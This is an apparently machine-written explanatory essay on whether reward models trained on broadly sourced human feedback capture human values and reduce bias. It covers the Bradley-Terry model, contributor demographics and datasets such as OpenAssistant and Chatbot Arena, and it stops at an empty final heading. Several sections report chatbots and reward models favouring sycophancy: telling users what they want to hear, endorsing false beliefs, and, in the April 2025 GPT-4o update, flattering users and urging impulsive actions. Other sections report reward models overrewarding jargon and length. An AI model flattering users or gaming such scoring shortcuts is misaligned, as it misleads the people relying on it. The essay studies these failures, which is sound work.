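# Does a reward model trained on broadly sourced human feedback capture the range of human values and reduce bias?

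## What does a reward model learn, and what is claimed for broad feedback?

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to any answer a chatbot might write. To train it, people read a prompt and two or more possible answers, and pick the best one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model can predict fairly well which of two new answers people would pick, and it gives that answer the higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of the big chatbots of recent years were trained with some form of it.

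A reward model's score takes the place of a person's judgement, so it matters a good deal whose judgements the model learned from. One common proposal is broad sourcing, which means collecting choices from many people in many places, often by letting anyone join. Supporters hope the resulting score will reflect the range of human values and be less biased. Whether it does either depends on how people's choices are turned into a score.

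### From choices to scores

OpenAI documented the steps in unusual detail for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team began with GPT-3, a base model (a language model trained only to predict text). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked answers produced by the models, called candidate answers, with four to nine for each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The prompts, candidate answers and recorded choices together make up the preference data, which in this case covered about 33,000 prompts. A contributor is anyone whose choices enter such data, whether a volunteer, a paid worker or a user of the product.

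The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. To connect that number with people's choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. In the notation of Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, it comes to this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

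Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If answer A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95.

Training means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people really made. For one comparison the penalty, or loss, is

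loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them pick A. No pair of scores can match every choice. The average loss is lowest when the formula returns 0.6, which requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The average loss is 0.693 with a gap of zero and 0.673 with a gap of 0.41. If the model put A ahead by 2 points, the loss would rise to 0.927, because the choices of the 40 people who picked B would add much more to it. A 90/10 split produces a gap of about 2.2.

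So the reward model learns the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. A difference of 0.41 could mean that 60 people strongly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent.

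Unlike in the example, InstructGPT never had 100 people compare the same pair. To save money, the team usually had a single contractor label each comparison. A 60/40 split therefore shows up only across many similar pairs, and which pairs count as similar depends on what the reward model learns.

In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No person reviews the answers, so nothing in this stage corrects skewed scores.

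### Prompts, candidate answers and people

Each record in the preference data links a prompt, some candidate answers and the person who judged them. All three can be skewed, and a wider pool of contributors directly changes only who does the judging.

The choice of prompts limits which disagreements the feedback can record. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English, and the largest category, at 45.6%, was requests to generate text. People who disagree deeply about religion or punishment may agree about a product description, and the feedback won't record their disagreement unless the prompts raise those subjects. Filtering can also keep disagreements out of the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*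 (2025), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, the developers removed potentially unsafe material, including answers with bias and stereotypes. This was sensible for the contributors' sake, but it gave them fewer chances to mark such answers down.

Contributors can also choose only among the candidate answers they are shown. NVIDIA's team drew these from 17 models and showed contributors answers from two of them for each prompt. InstructGPT's candidate answers came from OpenAI's own models, which were all related. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer need not be correct, or even good, because it was only preferred to the alternatives, and all of the answers may have been poor.

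The last selection is of people, and it continues after recruitment. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and kept those who did well on a screening test, which partly measured their agreement with the researchers. NVIDIA's team filtered the labels. Where several people had rated the same pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. If five people rated a pair at 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the first answer, the rule would keep the first three ratings and drop the other two. The two people who preferred the second answer would have done the work but had no influence on the score.

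Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model series from five companies. The developers were mostly open about the format of the labeling task but gave much less detail about how they selected and trained labelers, how they chose prompts and what they filtered out.

### The claim, premise by premise

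González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give one of the fullest philosophical defences of broader feedback. They argue that people in different social positions notice different things, and that combining their views exposes blind spots a uniform group would miss. Diverse feedback may therefore contribute to a "more balanced and comprehensive" model, but developers would have to change how they select people, instruct them and combine their answers. Jan Leike and colleagues made a bolder claim in a 2018 proposal, where they called learning from feedback "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" so long as there is enough feedback (quoted in Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

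Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A wide pool of contributors contains the range of values in the target population, meaning the people whose values the reward model should reflect.
2. The contributors' choices express those values.
3. The fitted score preserves what the choices express.
4. So the score is less biased than one fitted to a narrow pool, and it captures the range of values.

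Showing that a reward model captures the full range of human values takes much more support than showing that a wide pool of people improves on a narrow one. As an invented example, say a wide pool contains 90% of the value differences in the population, 80% of those show up in people's choices, and 70% of what shows up survives in the score. About half of the original differences get through (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). A narrow pool that starts with 50% ends with 28%, so broad sourcing nearly doubles the result, but half of the differences are still missing. The wide pool is an improvement as long as the later losses don't get worse as the pool grows, but the score captures the full range only if every step is close to perfect.

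A wide pool of people will surely contain more of the range of human values than InstructGPT's contractors did. Ouyang and colleagues write that their group was "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect, and OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), concedes that the sources of influence on the data do not guarantee alignment with any broader group. But a wide pool may still miss part of the range, because an open invitation neither defines a target population nor sets quotas for the groups within it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building preference data to running a survey, which begins with those two steps.

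There is some evidence that a narrow pool of labelers does less harm than expected. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, especially since any two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. But all five groups came through the same hiring process, and most of the tasks were everyday writing, so strong disagreement between groups on a few moral tasks would barely change the average.

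The premise that choices express values may be the weakest one. InstructGPT's labelers had instructions to work out what the writer of the prompt wanted and to judge answers by criteria the researchers had set. A labeler who likes blunt answers but thinks the writer wants a gentle one should pick the gentle one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this arrangement "extension", in which labelers extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under that arrangement, a more varied pool of labelers brings in more varied guesses about what OpenAI wants, which are not the same as more varied values.

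Even without such instructions, a labeler's click may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent labelers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that shift could have come from removing people with different views, rather than from reducing noise. Either way, the result makes it harder to treat every click as evidence of someone's values.

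The usual way to turn choices into a score is to fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled judgements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that recent work disputes the assumption behind this. The choices alone do not determine the score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces part of a reward model's leanings to its base model, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports marked differences even between reward models with similar training.

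### Broad, representative, comprehensive

People arguing about broad sourcing tend to use "broad", "representative" and "comprehensive" interchangeably. A feedback pool is broad if it includes many people from many places. It is representative if its make-up matches the target population on stated characteristics such as age, sex or country. Preference data is comprehensive if it can reflect every value difference in the target population, and a reward model's score is comprehensive only if it also preserves those differences.

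Feedback from many countries may still not represent the public. González Barman and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback buttons had reached users in 193 countries by January 2024, but they suspect that the people who press them are younger and better educated than the general public. Even a representative sample can miss less common values. If one person in 200 holds a particular conviction, a random sample of 100 people has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including nobody who holds it. A sample that matches the population on age and sex may also differ greatly from it on religion if religion was not one of the matching criteria.

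Which of these properties a developer should want depends on what the contributors are for. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which has a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which mirrors the population's proportions. If the aim is to estimate what a community thinks, proportions matter, as in a poll. If the aim is to find out how an answer might hurt people, range matters more, because those at risk may be few and may be the only ones who see the problem. If contributors act as a sort of small legislature with a right to decide, their standing comes from random and representative selection, so a crowd of volunteers would lack it, however large.

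### Two kinds of bias

"Bias" causes even more confusion because it can mean two things. Sampling bias is a systematic gap between the contributors' preferences and the target population's. Social bias is scoring that favours or demeans a social group without good reason. A wider pool of contributors can reduce sampling bias without changing social bias.

Suppose a reward model is meant to represent a town but is trained on the choices of the town's programmers. The programmers prefer short answers 80 to 20, while the town as a whole prefers fuller ones 60 to 40. For a prompt asking for a joke, 60% of both groups prefer a candidate answer that mocks a local minority. If a random sample of townspeople replaces the programmers, the gap in reward scores on length changes from 1.39 in favour of short answers to 0.41 in favour of fuller ones, which matches the town's preference. The gap on the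 joke stays at 0.41 in favour of mockery, so the reward model still rewards the chatbot for mocking the minority even though the sampling bias is gone.

González Barman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own proposal. They write that a truly pluralistic panel may include people with sexist or racist values. They don't think such values should guide the instructions given to evaluators, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer boundary. That seems a reasonable choice, but the boundary comes from outside the panel and excludes some of the values that people hold.

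OpenAI's screening test also made its pool of labelers less representative of the public, because Ouyang and colleagues selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But it did no better than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests that use pairs of sentences to expose stereotypes. The team did not compare pools of different breadth, so these results don't show what effect a wider pool would have had.

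## Why would a wider pool of contributors reduce bias?

One reason to widen the pool is that a few people supplied much of the feedback used to train early models. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired 56 contractors to write sample answers and compare candidate ones for a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the top five contractors provided about half of the data.

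Such uneven contributions make a pool effectively smaller than its headcount. Chance in who joins the pool affects the data about as much as it would with 1/Σw² equal contributors, where Σw² is the sum of each person's squared share of the data. By this measure, WebGPT's 56 contractors are equivalent to at most 18 equal contributors. Anthropic's pool is equivalent to at most about 31, even if thousands of people supplied the remaining 20%.

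Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. They describe these people as overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34. The evidence for this description is limited, because only nine of the 50 papers that trained large language models documented their workforce well.

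Anthropic's pool was narrow partly by choice. The team tried recruiting from the general and international workforce on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and thought the data was considerably worse, though it based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It then worked mainly with US-based workers and kept the ones who wrote well, without filtering them by the quality of their choices. It later found that these workers agreed with its own researchers only about 63% of the time. The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the light checking, but a pool of 20 people may be too small for that.

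### Averaging out individual quirks

A wider pool of contributors would reduce bias largely through averaging. If one contributor loves exclamation marks and another can't stand them, a reward model trained only on their feedback may learn something odd about exclamation marks. With 2,000 people, such quirks should mostly cancel.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the target population prefers answer A to answer B, and uses the share among contributors as an estimate. If the contributors choose independently of one another, the expected error is

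squared error = (shared slant)² + (individual variance) / (number of contributors)

The shared slant is the sampling bias, and the individual variance measures how much contributors differ from one another. For example, the slant might be 0.1, meaning this kind of contributor picks A 10 percentage points too often. The individual spread (standard deviation) might be 0.5, which is about right for a choice between two answers when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

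With 20 contributors, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.25/20 = 0.0225, so the typical error is 0.15. With 2,000 contributors, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.25/2,000 = 0.010125, so the typical error is 0.10, a third lower with a hundred times as many people. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the first 200 people, who bring the typical error down to 0.11. Even a million people would leave it at 0.10, because adding more people of the same kind can't reduce the slant.

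The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out a more favorable result for majority votes in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, every voter has the same chance of picking it, that chance is above 50%, and the voters' mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

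The theorem applies only when there is a fact for the voters to be right about, such as whether a poem has the correct number of syllables. There is probably no such fact about whether a joke is funny, but there is one about how many people in the target population find it funny, and a developer can treat each contributor's judgment as a noisy estimate of that number. This extends the cancellation argument to tastes and values, but it also treats a rare moral conviction as noise, so averaging removes it along with contributors' stylistic quirks. Cancellation is therefore a reason to expect a more accurate average, but not a fuller range of values.

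### Missing groups and missing knowledge

A wider pool can also reduce the slant itself, if the new contributors bring the pool's mix closer to the population's. For example, if a population has two equal groups, and 80% of the first and 40% of the second prefer answer A, then 60% of the population prefers A. In a pool with 90% of its members from the first group, the share is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If recruitment changes the mix to 60/40, the share falls to 64%.

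The error has fallen from 16 points to 4, though the pool is no larger. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B has fallen from 1.15 to 0.58, and the correct gap is 0.41. The mix of contributors can matter far more than their number. A pool of 50, with 25 people drawn at random from each group, would typically miss the true share by about 6 points, while a pool of 2,000 in a 90/10 mix would miss it by about 16.

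This is the best argument for broad sourcing as a way to correct sampling bias, and it holds whenever recruitment brings the mix of contributors closer to the population's. But the example assumes that the people who join are typical of their own group. That assumption can also fail in open projects, because the people who join tend to be unusual in other ways.

González Barman and colleagues worry about blind spots, which are another reason to include missing groups. In their example from primatology, researchers long explained social hierarchies through the behaviour of male animals, and the active role of females became apparent only when more women entered the field. But those women could publish evidence and argue with their colleagues. González Barman and colleagues themselves draw on the idea that results earn trust by surviving open discussion among a diverse group. Contributors to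 preference data usually work alone and click on an answer. If one person in 50 sees that an answer is subtly insulting, the other 49 never hear why, and the data record the objection only as 2% of the vote.

Much the same problem affects specialist knowledge. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, an essay from soon after ChatGPT's release, argues that only an open project could gather feedback from enough experts. It suggests that ChatGPT got the syllable count of haiku wrong perhaps because too few poets had carefully checked its attempts. The essay's author also admits to being unable to usefully rate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a reward model trained only on that author's feedback would be no better at rating it.

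Accepting feedback from anyone lets poets contribute, but it doesn't give their votes any special weight. Suppose 60 out of 99 ordinary contributors prefer a haiku with a lovely image and one syllable too many. If a poet joins and votes against it, its share drops from 60.6% to 60.0%. For the poet's knowledge to matter, the developers would have to send haiku to poets or count their votes more heavily, and both require knowing which contributors are poets. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous contributor ID to every piece of feedback and documenting people's backgrounds as far as privacy allows, which would at least make this possible.

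The argument from specialist knowledge also applies to fewer cases than the essay suggests. A program can run code against tests or check a formal proof, so these tasks don't need a crowd of raters. Specialists matter most where no such check exists, as with a medical diagnosis or a summary of a legal dispute.

### A say for the people affected

Unlike the arguments above, one argument for a wide pool doesn't depend on making scores more accurate. A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people affects what they read and how they get advice, so perhaps they should have a say in its behaviour whether or not their participation improves it. People defend voting rights in the same way. A country that restricted the vote to its best-informed citizens would wrong everyone else, even if it got slightly better policies.

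Kirk and colleagues appeal to this principle when they call it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements with broad social effects. They suggest basing those judgements on existing legal systems, which have at least some democratic standing. The essay on open-sourcing reward models calls more simply for the values governing the future to be "visible to all and decided on by the people".

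This may be the most durable argument for broad sourcing, because no experiment on accuracy can refute it. But it doesn't show that a reward model captures the range of human values or reduces bias. Even a perfectly fair vote can produce a score that demeans a minority, and the result may not reflect the losing side's values at all.

An open invitation is also not enough, because a few people may still supply most of the data. If 20 people supply 80% of a project's data and 10,000 others supply the rest, each of the 20 has 4% of the influence, while each of the others has on average 0.002%, one two-thousandth as much. Although all 10,020 people took part, it would be odd to say that they decided anything together.

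### When contributors make the same mistake

Votes can be statistically dependent even when voters don't influence one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it a tempting error to assume otherwise. Voters may rely on the same misleading witness, share the same concepts or sit in the same hot room. Such common causes usually push their judgements in the same direction, even when the ballot is secret.

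Anthropic's workers, for example, were told that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well sourced, and a worker paid by the task has little reason to click on it. If each contributor has only a 40% chance of picking the answer without the dead link, Condorcet's arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable. The majority in a group of 11 gets the right answer about 25% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 gets it about 2% of the time. The entry concludes that larger groups plausibly do better across the whole set of questions, but that even enormous ones remain fallible.

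Some causes of shared bias affect only one kind of rater pool. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could change what raters prefer, perhaps towards answers that offer quick and intense emotional validation. Random variation in raters' moods would average out, but if hundreds of people work for the same contractor and spend their shifts reading disturbing material, their choices may all move in the same direction. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is. If the effect is real, broad sourcing should help, because people scattered across homes and countries don't share a workplace.

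Other common causes may affect nearly everyone, so recruiting another group would not cancel them. The best-studied candidate is people's preference for being agreed with. In chatbot research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief they have mentioned.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when people's choices would teach a reward model to favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. For a prompt containing such a belief, they compare every answer that agrees with the user to every answer that corrects the user. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer, and then average the results. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, a positive average means the reward model gives agreeing answers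 higher scores on average.

A few cases in which people strongly object to flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly enjoy it. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the agreement is so absurd that 95% prefer the correction. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so the reward model leans slightly towards correction even though the agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs.

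The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the tilt isn't caused by having too few contributors. A politically balanced pool doesn't remove it either. One user may be sure that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and another may be sure it doesn't. Contributors who are evenly split on the economics could still prefer whichever answer agrees with the user. The reward model would then learn to favor agreement without learning a slant on wages.

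Shapira and colleagues then measured how common the tilt is in existing reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers for each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment tested reward models, not people, so it can't show how much of the tilt came from contributors.

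They also conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers than when the judge is independent, because the writer shares any misconception the prompt contains. This matters for open projects because one of the cheapest ways to broaden the pool is to ask users to rate their own chats, which makes each user both writer and judge.

### Agreement in very large pools

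OpenAI tried something close to this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, a far larger group than any team of contractors. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the problem.

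OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this was not a clean test of broad feedback. The company blamed the combination, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Still, users in a small trial before launch seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company went with the users and launched a version with a fault that a few paid insiders had noticed but the broader group's ratings hadn't shown.

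Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, with more mixed results. They used an AI grader to rate how far each answer went along with the user, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answers. The first dataset, HH-RLHF, is the public version of Anthropic's crowdworker data. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The third, Community Alignment, has contributors from five countries, sampled to study differences in values.

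| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In every dataset the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. When the answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So the preference for agreement is modest, and almost absent in Community Alignment. Much of it is also harmless, because people often preferred agreement when the user was right, by more than 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

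The last column is more worrying for open projects. Chatbot Arena, the most open of the three, had by far the strongest preference for endorsing invalid moral claims, well above that of Anthropic's small group of crowdworkers. Its overall gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Open participation clearly did not produce resistance to flattery. Community Alignment did much better, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that representative pools and deliberate sampling for diversity may help.

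The comparison can't establish this, though it is a reasonable hope. The three projects differed in their prompts, their candidate answers and the role they gave contributors, and any of these could explain the gaps. Categories needed only just over 100 cases to be reported, so a figure like −2.3 may reflect no preference. A proper test would give the same answers and instructions to an open crowd and a representative sample.

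### Length, lists and confidence

People also share tastes in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, contributors chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A language model then rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and AI judges chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested, which also included sycophancy and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Lists caused the least disagreement,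 at about 15%, because people also like them.

Part of what looks like a shared human taste is an exaggeration added in training. People leaned slightly towards jargon in the original data, and the reward models turned this into a strong preference that the human judges did not share. A larger pool would measure the slight lean more precisely, but it wouldn't stop the reward model from relying too heavily on jargon as a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses.

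Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, correct a finished reward model directly. Many reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of internal features. The method finds the direction in those features that goes with a given attribute, such as length, a confident tone or sycophancy, and reduces the weight along it. If w is the list of weights and C is the direction for length, the new weights are

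w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along the length direction. The method sets λ separately for each attribute, making the edit as large as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Given a new dataset, it identifies which attributes affect the scores most and applies those edits, without requiring data on which answers people preferred.

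Averaged over five reward models, the edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of superficial bias. The largest gain came on a set built from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. On that set, the unedited models picked the preferred answer only about 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, and the edited models picked it about 51% of the time. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model also became less wordy and less sycophantic, while an AI judge rated their quality about the same. The edits required no new contributors, so for biases of this kind, repairing the reward model looks cheaper and more reliable than widening the pool.

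### Which shared tastes are errors?

Someone has to tell Liu and colleagues' method which attributes to correct, and a defender of broad sourcing can fairly object to the selection. If 65% of people prefer answers with lists, a reward model that leans towards lists represents them correctly. The error formula then has no slant, because the target population has the same taste as the contributors. Bharadwaj and colleagues build this point into their standard, by which an ideal reward model favours a feature about as often as people do and only the excess counts as bias.

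Agreement raises the same issue. Some people want sympathy before advice, and in many places people value tact and find bluntness rude. Engineers who removed warmth from a model's answers because it resembles flattery would impose their own manners on everyone else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this by counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or challenge. Shapira and colleagues similarly propose subtracting a penalty from the reward only when an answer endorses a false belief. Both approaches require someone to judge which beliefs are false, which is fairly easy for trivia and much harder for moral questions.

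One workable test is whether people would stand by their choice if they knew more. Anthropic's workers would presumably have rejected the answers with dead links if they had clicked the links, so that preference was a mistake by their own standards. Most people who like lists would still like them. Flattery is harder to classify, since a person can enjoy it in the moment and still want, on the whole, to hear the truth. Recording which of two answers people prefer doesn't distinguish these cases, however many choices are collected. Developers could ask some contributors to choose again after seeing a fact-check, which would cost more per comparison but would show which shared tastes people keep.

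## Who gives feedback when anyone may take part?

A project open to everyone can still end up with an unusual set of contributors, because taking part requires internet access and knowledge of a language the project supports. People also have to hear about the project, want to join it, and keep going after the first few tasks. Those who do the most work have the most influence on the reward model.

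A mild skew at each step can add up to a large one. If two groups are equal in size, but people in group A are 1.5 times as likely to have access, 1.5 times as likely to hear of the project, and likewise for joining and staying, group A will make up about 84% of the pool (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 members for each member of group B). If each member of group A also does 1.5 times as much work, the group will supply about 88% of the data. This can happen even when nobody is turned away and no single step looks especially unfair. The steps can also offset one another, for instance when a group that rarely hears about a project contributes a lot once it joins, so the final mix is hard to predict without looking at the actual contributors.

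### Language and publicity

OpenAssistant is probably the best-documented open project. It was a volunteer effort to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT, and anyone could contribute through its website. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, rated messages for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies. By April 2023 they had produced most of a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. (About 5% of the messages came from language models.)

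Thirty-five languages is a lot, but two of them account for 71% of the messages. These are some of the counts OpenAssistant published with the data:

| Language | Messages | Share of all messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 71,956 | 44.6% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 26.7% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 5.6% |
| German | 5,279 | 3.3% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 3.1% |
| Catalan | 2,260 | 1.4% |
| Basque | 947 | 0.6% |
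| Arabic | 666 | 0.4% |
| Bengali | 82 | 0.05% |
| Hindi | 0 | 0% |

The number of speakers doesn't explain this order. Catalan has more than three times as many messages as Arabic, and even Basque, with under a million speakers, has more than Arabic. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English share to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source programmers, and the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, including Carlos Santana, whom they thank by name. Many Catalan and Basque speakers may have heard of the project in the same way, since most of them also speak Spanish.

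People who speak the missing languages do use chatbots. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of active ChatGPT users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, followed by Portuguese and Arabic. Arabic supplied only one in 240 of OpenAssistant's messages, though OpenAssistant collected its data years earlier, when Arabic speakers may have used chatbots much less.

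English was even more dominant on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Voting jumped whenever the site added new models or updated its ranking, which suggests that many voters followed AI news.

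A voting site in the volunteers' own language can still draw a narrow group if it is advertised mainly to that group. For *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), Holm, Hansen and Nielsen set up a site entirely in Danish, open to any Danish speaker. Volunteers tried at least three of 100 ready-made prompts on two models whose names were hidden, then chose the model they preferred. Most of the advertising ran on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals, and the volunteers who gave their details were disproportionately young, male and employed in AI. The site had 477 responses when the paper was written, and the team was still trying to broaden the group.

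### Who wanted to join

OpenAssistant, unusually, surveyed its contributors about themselves. The organisers posted a questionnaire on the project's server on Discord, a group-chat service popular with gamers and programmers, and 270 people answered. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education, knowledge of AI and reasons for joining varied much more. It was the first community project of this kind for 111 of them (41%), while more than half had contributed to others.

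The 270 respondents are only about 2% of the volunteers, and they were not randomly selected. Kilcher and colleagues point out that the questionnaire mainly reached people who were on Discord around the time of the announcement, and that active contributors were more likely to reply. With a random sample of 270, the share of men would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply here. The paper's discussion of limitations nevertheless presents the figures as if they described all the annotators.

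Only a very strong recruitment bias could produce the result by itself, though. Men outnumbered all other respondents by about eight to one. If male volunteers were twice as likely as the rest to see and answer the questionnaire, the true share of men would still be about 80%. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 67%, and if they were eight times as likely, it would be about half.

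The bias towards active contributors is also less of a problem than it looks, because they supply most of the ratings. If active contributors on Discord resemble those elsewhere, a survey that mostly reaches them may describe the people behind the ratings better than a survey of everyone who ever signed up.

Timing may explain part of the gender gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) estimates, by inferring gender from first names, that women did not reach approximate parity among ChatGPT's users until 2025. A volunteer project launched today might therefore attract a more even mix, at least if it advertised outside AI circles.

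Chiang and colleagues made only an informed guess about who votes on Chatbot Arena, expecting mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. To check the quality of the votes, they had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons for each of two pairs of models. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that the voters were reasonably careful, but agreement with Berkeley graduate students doesn't show whether the voters' tastes resemble the public's.

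### Staying and contributing heavily

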